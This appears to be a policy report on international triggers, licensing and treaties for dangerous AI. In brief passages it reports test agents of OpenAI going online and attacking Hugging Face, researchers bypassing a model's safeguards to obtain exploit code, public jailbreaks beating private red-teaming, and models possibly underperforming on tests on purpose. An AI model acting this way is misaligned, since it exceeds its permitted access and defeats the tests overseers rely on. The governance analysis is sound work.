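On 22 January 2020 the committee on the new coronavirus could not agree on whether to declare a global health emergency, and it met again the next day (WHO, 2020). Its chair, Didier Houssin, said half the members wanted a declaration (Down To Earth, *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'*, 2020). The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decided against one, explaining that this was an emergency in China but had "not yet become a global health emergency" (KFF Health News, *WHO Holds Off On Declaring Global Emergency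 Over Coronavirus*, 2020). He declared one on 30 January.

Tom Solomon, who directed a British research unit on emerging infections, told the Science Media Centre that reported cases of the virus were doubling every couple of days. At that rate, they would have risen about elevenfold during the one-week delay between the two decisions. Another expert pointed out that the WHO had also been slow to declare emergencies over two large Ebola outbreaks.

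What governments did afterwards probably mattered more. On 30 January the committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread with strong measures. Many did little, and an international review later called February 2020 a lost month. The WHO's declaration was highly visible and did not have to wait for a vote, but governments had not agreed what each would do in response.

The committee also had only two choices, and in January it asked for an intermediate level of alert. A body for AI should have several levels from the start. It would also have trouble detecting some threats, because a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may be invisible to everyone except its developer. The WHO usually doesn't have this problem, because other countries can detect an epidemic when infected travellers arrive.

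The UN's five-level hunger scale, which runs from minimal food insecurity to famine, comes closest to an automatic trigger, because intervention can follow once a country passes level 2, according to The Global Observatory. In a famine, at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. The findings carry weight because these measures mean the same thing in every country and aid agencies know roughly what each level calls for, although donors still have to provide the money.

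But a threshold based on deaths can only be crossed after people have died. The UN declared a famine in two regions of Somalia on 20 July 2011, after months of warnings. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people died in the crisis, roughly half of them before the declaration. Some aid programmes now pay out when a forecast crosses a threshold, so families get cash or food before they run out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites evidence from 12 countries that such programmes helped people eat better, skip fewer meals and sell fewer belongings out of need.

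An AI trigger should likewise be based partly on forecasts, but these would be less reliable. Aid workers have seen many droughts and know how often they lead to hunger, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. A country with a leading AI company would also seldom welcome a restriction on that company's product, whereas a hungry country usually wants food aid.

### A ladder of responses

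A body with only one strong response will hesitate to use it, as the WHO did in January 2020. Governments can instead agree on several responses, from minor, reversible steps to disruptive ones.

| Response | Who could start it | Finding that might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice to developers and exposed governments | The body's staff | A credible but unconfirmed report |
| Joint testing by several institutes | The body's staff, with the developer's agreement | A worrying test result or near miss |
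| Public alert | The head of the body | A confirmed danger that the public or operators can reduce |
| Recommended conditions on a model | An expert committee | A dangerous ability combined with weak safeguards |
| Meeting of states | The head of the body or a few governments | A danger that one government cannot contain |
| Binding restriction | Governments, under national law or a treaty | A severe harm that milder steps would probably not prevent |

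The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how the ladder could work. In late May 2026, when OpenAI staff saw test agents using a message board and going online, a private notice to other developers would have been enough. On 16 July, when Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown agent, the body could have issued a public alert and asked every developer to check its logs. After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, it would have made sense to start joint testing and recommend conditions, such as independent checks that test systems are cut off from the internet. A binding restriction would have been harder to justify because OpenAI had already locked away the model mainly responsible.

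The body should be free to skip steps. If someone stole a frontier model's parameters, governments should meet that day. If a flaw is unrepaired, the body might skip the public alert because it could help attackers. Each step needs a deadline, because otherwise a government could answer every new warning with another round of tests. For instance, the rules could require the body to publish a decision after 30 days to do more, do less or continue, with its reasons.

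Conditions that begin as recommendations could later become licence requirements, and a treaty could use the top level of the ladder to trigger a pause in development.

### When acting is worth the cost

Weather forecasters use a simple rule to decide when someone should act on an uncertain warning. Acting pays, on average, if

probability of the harm > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would avert.

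Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost $2 billion. If the model contributed to a disaster, the loss would be $500 billion, but the delay would give defenders time to prevent 40% of it. The delay would therefore avert $200 billion, and it pays if the probability of the disaster is above

2 ÷ 200 = 1%.

This example shows why the exact probability matters even when it is small. The experts' epidemic estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% fall under the same phrase on the British scale, but if the example's costs applied to them, the delay would be worthwhile only at 1.5%.

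A stronger measure is justified only if its extra expected benefit over a weaker one exceeds its extra cost. Suppose a longer restriction would cost $50 billion and avert 80% of the loss, or $400 billion. Considered alone, it appears worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 12.5%. But it would cost $48 billion more than the short delay and avert $200 billion more, so governments should prefer it only above 24%. Between 1% and 24%, the short delay is better. A private notice costs so little that it can be worthwhile at a tiny fraction of 1%, which is a good reason to let staff send one without asking governments.

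The rule leaves out several things that governments care about, including how easily a mistake can be corrected. A government can quickly end a mistaken delay, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The rule also works poorly for the worst disasters. If the loss were $50 trillion, the same delay would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.01%, and no assessor can reliably tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% chance.

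This calculation also leaves out who pays for the delay. If the developer's home country bore the full $2 billion but would suffer only a tenth of the disaster's damage, preventing the disaster would save it $20 billion. That country would do better to refuse the delay unless the probability of disaster was above 10%, while countries that paid nothing would want the delay at almost any probability. Between 1% and 10%, the delay would benefit the world overall, but the only government able to order it would have a reason not to. The Montreal Protocol's members reduced a similar conflict through their fund, which had received over $2 billion in pledges by 2007. Governments could similarly share the cost of delaying a model, but paying a wealthy AI company not to release something would be unpopular and could encourage it to exaggerate its losses.

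False alarms also do harm. If governments acted every time the probability reached exactly 1%, about 99 of every 100 delays would guard against a disaster that was not going to happen. The rule already accounts for the money spent on those delays, but not for people losing patience. If operators began to ignore the warnings and used the extra time poorly, a delay might avert only 20% of the loss, and would then be worthwhile only when the probability was above 2%. A body can limit this loss of patience by publishing the probability with each warning and explaining afterwards why an alarm was reasonable, or admitting that it was not.

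### Acting before the evidence is clear

The UN's panel warns that proof of a danger may come too late to act on, a problem it calls the "evidence dilemma." It considers the problem serious but not insurmountable, and suggests measures including more realistic tests and continuous monitoring after release. The warning applies most clearly to harms that spread quickly or cannot be undone.

There is a good case for waiting when the evidence is likely to improve soon. Forecasters expected AI to help beginners in a biology laboratory much more than it did in the trial with mid-2025 models, so a strict rule based on their forecasts would have rested on a mistake. Early rules can also write the wrong measure into law, and delaying access to models can harm people. The Panel reports that advanced models helped raise monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April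 2026. If governments had kept those models from defenders, many flaws would have gone unfixed for longer.

But governments can estimate the cost of waiting. In the example above, suppose the yearly chance of the disaster is 4%. The chance over the next three months is then about 1%, so waiting that long for another study would cost about $2 billion in expected losses that acting now could avert. The study would be worth waiting for only if it had a good chance of changing the decision and saving more than that.

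The ozone treaties suggest that governments can act on a danger before they are certain of it. In 1985 they signed a convention that committed them to research and sharing information but set no limits on any chemical. They added limits in 1987, when DeSombre says the danger was still largely theoretical, and tightened them as the science improved. The same approach would suit AI well if the reviews were much more frequent. The United Nations University (2025) also concluded that emerging technologies such as AI need faster reporting than traditional expert panels provide. Governments could adopt the lower steps of the ladder now, because these impose little burden and are easy to reverse, and set a date within months to reconsider the rest. The exception is the release of a very capable open-weight model, which can't be undone once there is proof of harm.

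### Where to draw the line

Any trigger needs a threshold, and companies and governments will have reasons to stay just below it.

| Threshold | Main advantage | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Known early and fairly easy to check | Stop just below the limit, or train a smaller model to copy a larger one |
| Tested capability | Close to the actual danger | Train on the test, or give the model poor tools |
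| Incidents | Based on real events | Monitor less, or describe events as minor |
| Estimated risk | Combines all the evidence | Choose agreeable experts, or adjust the assumptions |

A threshold based on the computing power used in training does not count improvements made after training. The Panel notes that developers now make models more capable by letting them use more computing power while working on an answer. Training computing power is therefore a poor measure of danger, but the threshold is still useful for deciding which models to test, since a government can apply it before a model exists.

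Tested capability is a better basis for requiring safeguards, provided outsiders run the tests. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross thresholds the developers set themselves, but the Panel points out that no standard method or outside check confirms those decisions. Small details of a test can decide the result. For example, a trigger that required a model to break into AISI's hardest cyber range within 24 hours in most runs would have missed GPT-6 Astra. A model might also underperform on purpose.

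Incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss, but they arrive late, and the definition of an incident can exclude obvious cases, as California's apparently did with the Hugging Face attack. A threshold based only on incidents would also reward a company for not looking for them. An incident threshold makes most sense as a backstop that applies regardless of test results.

Estimated risk fits the cost rule best, because the rule needs a probability. But if everyone knows that an estimate of 1% will stop a release, an assessor under pressure may find reasons to write 0.9%. Assessors should therefore not choose the threshold, and their earlier estimates and accuracy scores should be public.

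Using two thresholds makes gaming harder, but governments must decide whether a model has to cross one or both. Suppose each threshold misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the mistakes are independent. If a model has to cross both, the rule misses 36% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If crossing either is enough, it misses 4% and wrongly flags 19%.

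| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either is crossed | 4% | 19% |
| Act only if both are crossed | 36% | 1% |

For private notices and joint tests, crossing either threshold should be enough, because a false alarm does little harm. But if one trick defeated both thresholds, this rule could miss up to 20% of dangerous models instead of 4%. For a binding restriction, governments will probably require both thresholds to be crossed. In this example, they would then miss more than a third of dangerous models, so the notices and joint tests would have to continue for unrestricted models.

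## Using assessments to license AI across borders

A binding restriction on a model has to come from a government that can enforce it, so any international licensing of AI must work through national powers. Cross-border licensing would tie those powers to shared requirements, so that a developer that one country refused could not simply release the same model from another. In 2026 the United States, the EU and China each used, gained or proposed powers of this kind, but separately and with different ideas of what needs permission.

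### What could need a licence

| Subject of the licence | When the government decides | Useful evidence from an assessment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before it trains large models | Its incident record and security | Does not cover each model |
| Training run | Before training starts | Forecasts based on earlier models | Nobody can test the model yet |
| Release | Before customers get the model | Tests of abilities and safeguards | Too late for theft or internal accidents |
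| Chips and data centres | Before a sale or a large computing job | Which buyers and states pose a risk | Little effect on finished models |

Regulators can use an assessment to set requirements for every licence holder. For example, if assessors find that thieves could steal a frontier model's parameters, regulators can make better security a condition of all licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses a five-level security scale from RAND and notes that no company then met level three, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. The paper also proposes that developers submit a "safety case" before a large training run, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, similar to what nuclear plant operators write.

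Regulators can also use a finding about one model to set the terms of its licence, such as limits on who may use its hacking abilities. A serious finding can justify suspending the licence. Suspension should require stronger evidence than limits on use because it affects every user at once, and it should come with an end date and a right of appeal.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would write minimum standards with national regulators and then audit states. National regulators would still issue the licences, while the organization's auditors would check whether each state had put the standards into law and whether its officials could enforce them.

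In the paper's example, a certified state would require a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. The developer would have to describe the data, training method and hardware in advance. Companies that trained such models would need their own licence, which would depend on their security and compliance record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence and would have to turn away unlicensed customers.

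States would enforce certification through trade. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips and models to them. A state might have to write these bans into its own law before it could get a certificate. Punishment would then happen by default, and a government would have to change its law to avoid it, whereas governments normally hope that another will punish the rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version could unravel if a few large markets, or even one, left.

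The scheme's size also matters at the start, because countries have more reason to join if certified states buy more of their AI exports. Suppose a country's companies earn $2 billion a year from AI exports, and a good regulator would cost $200 million. If certified states buy 60% of those exports, staying out puts $1.2 billion at risk. If they buy only 5%, it risks $100 million, which is less than the regulator would cost, so the government saves money by ignoring the scheme.

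The import ban is too broad as proposed. A carmaker may have used a coding assistant from an uncertified state to write some of its software, and customs officers could not tell. Trager and colleagues point to the certificates that track wood from forest to shop, and to ways of marking digital files, but wood is much easier to trace than a chatbot's advice. A ban limited to AI services and products that contain a model would be more workable.

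Leaving inspections to the home regulator also protects trade secrets, because foreign officials would not see how a company trains its models. But the international organisation would need some of that knowledge to keep its standards current, including any limit based on computing power. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began using governments' secret intelligence after the Gulf War, showed it to only a few staff and punished leaks. They expect leading states to withhold some information anyway.

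### How well audits and blacklists have worked

The plan borrows most from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and crews, but leaves enforcement to other governments. China accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if it was issued under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself and can bar a country's airlines if its regulator fails. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones until September 2023.

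Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. The decline is weak evidence that audits improve safety, because better engines, radar and training also made flying safer, and ICAO did not start auditing states until the 1990s.

The International Maritime Organization audits governments, but a shipowner can still register a vessel in a country with lenient officials. Ports therefore keep their own inspectors, who can detain a foreign ship even if its certificates are valid. AI regulators would probably want a similar right to check a model that another certified state had approved.

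In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks countries' laws against 40 recommendations on money laundering and terrorist funding. It separately judges whether those laws achieve 11 practical outcomes, and it puts weak performers on a "grey" or "black" list. The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

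However, Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to measure, so the better laws may not have reduced it much. North Korea and Iran have spent years on the blacklist, but they had little access to Western finance left to lose. Listing seems to work on governments that depend on the countries doing the listing, which makes it much more promising for a mid-sized economy that wants American chips than for China.

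Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that found international treaties had mostly failed to achieve their aims, but those with trade or financial enforcement did much better. Selection may explain some of that difference, because governments accept trade penalties more readily when they already agree on the goal. All the major powers want safe airliners, for example, but Trager and colleagues accept that those powers' interests diverge more over AI.

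### Starting with chips, or with shared test results

Belfield proposes four institutions. National regulation would grow from today's notification rules into approval of training runs and releases. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose systems the agency had certified could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would run the largest training runs in a joint project with companies. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

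Every advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would randomly check that owners still had their chips. To look for secret training, an auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would fail to respond in time. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

Chips are a better point of control than imported goods, because they are physical and few companies can make them. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 makers of each item on the nuclear exporters' control list. But the plan assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous concentrations of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed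 that need. A finished model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train.

In a looser scheme with no certifying body, states would accept each other's test results but make their own decisions. If Japan's institute tested a model under agreed settings, Germany could use the report to set its own conditions instead of repeating the tests. Fewer testers would then need access to the version of the model without safeguards. Each state would need the full test records and the right to repeat a sample of the tests.

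Even friendly governments take a long time to trust each other's inspectors. The United States and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but it did not fully work for human medicines until July 2019. Still, shared testing is the most realistic place to begin, because an international network of institutes already exists and the United States belongs to it. However, governments would remain free to ignore an alarming report.

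### The national powers a scheme would join up

| Power | What the government can do, or could do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models on the market, restrict access to it and fine developers | In force |
| US export controls | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | Used in June 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse permission to release a model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Block dangerous models and place evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
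| FRONTIER Act | Block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Bill |
| China's export controls | License exports of 23 AI technologies | Draft |

The EU comes closest to having the powers a certified state would need. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and are weaker over models that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

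The United States has no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models. It describes only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

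Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 rejected mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department required licences for two models Anthropic had released that week, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5.

Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that the department feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use the models, even inside the United States. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said the directive had not specified the security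 concern. The company supported government power to block unsafe models, but only through a clear legal process.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same work to weaker models, many found the same flaws and all could write the exploit code. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost no added capability.

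Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* shows how differently officials saw the case. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is not neutral, and the government may have had other evidence, but on the public evidence the order was an overreaction. Officials could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before acting, or suspended it for a few days while they did so.

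The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, wording that a licensing authority would use.

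The other intervention concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman discussed it with Lutnick two days before the planned launch. After previewing the model to the government for a month, OpenAI released it on 26 June to only about 20 government-approved companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. The company also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and others.

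DW reports that officials worried about foreign militaries using such models to find software flaws. OpenAI had judged that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below the "Critical" level in its safety policy and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. The British results published in December support that judgment, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got into the hardest cyber range. A short delay for testing was defensible, but it is hard to see how any test could have led to a limit of 20 customers.

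China's commerce ministry proposed its controls on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use a model in China through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

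These powers are not yet compatible. The American order treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export, but the Chinese draft does not. EU rules cover what companies offer in Europe, wherever they are based. States would need to agree on what counts as crossing a border before they could recognise each other's licences.

### One model in three countries

Suppose a developer in a certified state builds a model called Heron. Without safeguards, it breaks into a well-defended test network in 18 of 20 runs. With safeguards, skilled testers still get it to succeed in two of 20. The assessing body has high confidence that Heron can break into such networks and moderate confidence that a determined criminal could get past the safeguards. It does not know how many criminals would try. It recommends conditions instead of a ban.

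The home regulator grants a six-month licence. Heron's public version must block advanced hacking requests, and only vetted defenders may use the full version. The parameters must stay in licensed data centres. The developer must report any serious incident within 48 hours and have the model retested after a major update.

The second country wants to join the scheme but failed its audit because its regulator cannot order a company to stop. The third country has never applied and ignores the finding.

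| | Certified home state | State that failed its audit | State outside the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version of Heron | Available | Available from servers in certified states | Available from servers in certified states |
| Full version | Vetted defenders | Nobody, except by special licence | Nobody |
| Advanced chips | Normal trade | None until it passes | None |
| Local rival models | Need a licence | Barred from certified markets | Barred from certified markets, but legal at home |
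| Way to get full access | – | Strengthen the regulator, or ask the international body to monitor companies | Apply and pass an audit |

Three months later, criminals get around Heron's safeguards and use it to break into a hospital's computers. The home regulator suspends the public version for 14 days, and the other certified states must do the same within a day. Meanwhile, testers check whether weaker models could have carried out the attack. If so, the suspension ends early and the regulator looks at the hospital's security. Otherwise, the developer has to fix the safeguards before Heron returns.

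In the fourth month, a company in the outside country releases a model as capable as Heron, with no safeguards. If Heron's conditions had been preventing 90% of its misuse, and half the attackers now switch to the new model, the conditions prevent only 45% of the original total. The licence was still worth having because it gave hospitals and others four months to repair their systems, though they benefit only if they used that time.

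### Open weights and remote access

The most serious objection to licensing is that nobody can enforce a licence's conditions once a developer publishes the model's parameters. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Contract terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's terms forbade it.

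Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access only as developers show that the risks are under control. Regulators could require a separate licence to publish parameters and grant it only after a period of restricted use without serious problems. That would work inside the scheme, but outside it governments can only slow the spread by controlling chips, and China's draft would make open-source exports easier. Licensing therefore does more to give defenders time than to permanently prevent anyone from getting these abilities.

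With remote access, the developer keeps control of the model but may not know who is using it. The Fable 5 order showed that a nationality rule works badly for a service people reach over the internet. It would be better to check identities only for the most dangerous functions and monitor the rest for suspicious use. A foreign intelligence service can still hire a front company with respectable papers, so these checks will mostly stop less capable attackers.

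### Who pays, and who waits

Licensing could protect the companies that are already ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI calling for outside testing and for bodies that could limit access to dangerous models. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the FAA. Demis Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body under government supervision, with voluntary reviews at first. Sam Altman's idea is close to jurisdictional certification, but his US-led forum would certify companies as well as countries. Critics fear that such rules would entrench the largest developers, which already have the lawyers and security teams to comply.

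A $5 million licensing process adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Small companies are best protected by a high compute threshold for licensing. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 20 times the example threshold in Trager and colleagues' paper but a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Belfield's. The higher threshold is fairer to small companies, but smaller models can be dangerous too, so regulators should be able to bring one into the licensing process if tests show a seriously dangerous ability.

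Poorer states could fail an audit simply because they cannot afford a specialist regulator, and the grey-list estimate suggests that failure could be expensive. Trager and colleagues would let these states ask the international organisation to monitor their companies, while the states kept the power to impose penalties. There is an encouraging precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped to train Kyrgyzstan's officials after ICAO's 2016 audit of the country. The scheme should offer this help before it imposes trade restrictions. Poorer states would also want influence on the board, which would be difficult to give them if it reserved seats for the leading AI powers, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear ones.

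An import ban might also be disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade rules allow restrictions that are necessary for safety or essential security, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised barrier to trade. The rules on technical standards also favour international standards over national ones, which gives governments a legal reason to base a ban on a shared assessment. Governments would still have to apply the same tests to their own companies, and the case for a ban would be weak if a model from an uncertified country scored no worse than a domestic model already on sale. How far existing trade law covers AI is also debatable.

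The last worry is that licensing will delay releases. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, so a 30-day review of each model could use up a third of that lead. Certifying states helps because the slow audits are of regulators rather than models, and a regulator that has passed can license a model quickly. The law should also set a default for when the regulator misses its deadline. If a model stays on the developer's servers, release under standard conditions is a reasonable default, since the regulator can still suspend it. If the developer plans to publish a very capable model's parameters, it should have to wait for the regulator's decision.

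## Using assessments in a treaty

A licensing scheme controls models one at a time, but a treaty could oblige its members to stop a whole class of development, including work by their own armed forces. Assessments can be used in such a treaty to start a restriction, adjust it as the technology changes, and end it. Three recent proposals each concentrate on one of these uses.

### Starting a pause

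*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which development continues unless an assessment leads to a pause. AI safety institutes would set a threshold for training computation. Developers of models above it would have to let public testers examine them at intervals during development, with access to some or all of their inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developers' security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China as members.

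The institutes would choose the threshold. In the earlier treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation would start at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range.

Agreeing on what "unacceptable" means would be harder still. The US nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a year. A treaty could apply the same limit to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The concerned forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise put that risk at 20% by 2100, or about 0.3% a year, roughly 30 times the limit. The sceptics put it at 0.12%, or about 0.002% a year, well below the limit. The treaty would therefore stop or allow development on the same evidence, depending on which group staffed the institutes.

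The proposal says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires governments to act only if the institutes determine that it does. Because tests can rarely rule out a dangerous ability, many frontier models would meet neither condition, and governments would not have to act on them. Some researchers would make the developer prove safety, while others want tests so clear that a bad result would persuade any government to intervene. As a compromise, a treaty could bar further training of a model whose risk is unclear for a fixed time, such as 60 days, while testers finish their work.

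The proposal also does not settle what happens if the institutes disagree. An institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so the testers with the best evidence would usually work for the government with the most to lose from a pause. Other members should at least be able to send observers and read the full test records.

### Adjusting a limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would limit AI training from the start, without waiting for an assessment to find danger. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody can predict how much training will produce a catastrophically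 dangerous model, and that once one exists, governments must also control its use, which is much more intrusive.

| Training computation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at the same scale. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit.

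Historically, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer still using 10²⁴ operations four years from now could build a model that would take 81 (3⁴) times as much computation today. That is about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, four times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. To slow this progress, the draft would ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or efficient. It would also let a technical body revise the limits.

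The head of that body could change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could therefore undo a tighter limit that hurt its own companies.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 states and no vetoes. If its members could not agree within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. Ten members made a quorum, so six votes could be enough to overrule both the United States and China. Neither country would be likely to sign that. The version with vetoes is more realistic, but it works worst when the two powers disagree about new evidence, which is when the members would most need an independent judgement.

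One remedy is to make the limit fall by default when the two powers disagree. The treaty could cut the limit to a third of its level each year, in line with past progress in algorithms, unless both powers accepted advice that a smaller cut was enough. If either power vetoed that advice, the full cut would still take effect.

### Ending the restrictions

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asked what should allow members to relax a limit like this one. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed includes a condition for ending the treaty once it has succeeded. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave. Finke rated several possible conditions for relaxing the limit in an AI treaty.

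| Reason for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Can be verified | Respects sovereignty | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

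Readiness tracks the risk best, and treaty members could ask a council of experts to judge readiness. But governments may disagree with the experts about how much risk to accept, or about whether mass unemployment should count alongside human extinction. Finke therefore considers asking the council narrower questions, such as whether a model can resist attempts to make it produce harmful output.

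Even a narrow test can mislead. In one case Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none found a method that worked on all ten test requests. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had depended on the private test, its members would have relaxed the limit too early.

A record without incidents is weaker evidence. It shows how safe AI is under the restrictions, which may reveal little about more capable models. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

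Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. Using the five years to develop conditions is sensible, but the option to end the treaty gives a member that wants that outcome a reason to reject every proposal. Continuing the limit by default would remove that incentive, although some states would then refuse to join.

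A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke intends this for cases where a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to catch up with the leading members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. Most treaties require more notice, and four months is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites.

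Four months' notice of withdrawal is probably long enough if inspectors stay until the notice expires. If they had to leave on the first day, a member could begin a secret training run as soon as it announced its withdrawal.

### What inspectors would have to check

All three proposals rely on counting chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about four years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, so the rule guards well against a banned run. It guards poorly against unreported smaller runs, because the same chips would take only 15 days to reach 10²², where reporting begins.

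Nuclear inspectors use a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. A comparable quantity for AI could be the number of chips needed to reach the banned training scale in 30 days, about 780 H100s running at half their peak speed. If algorithms became three times as efficient over a year, about 260 of these chips could then train an equally capable model in the same time.

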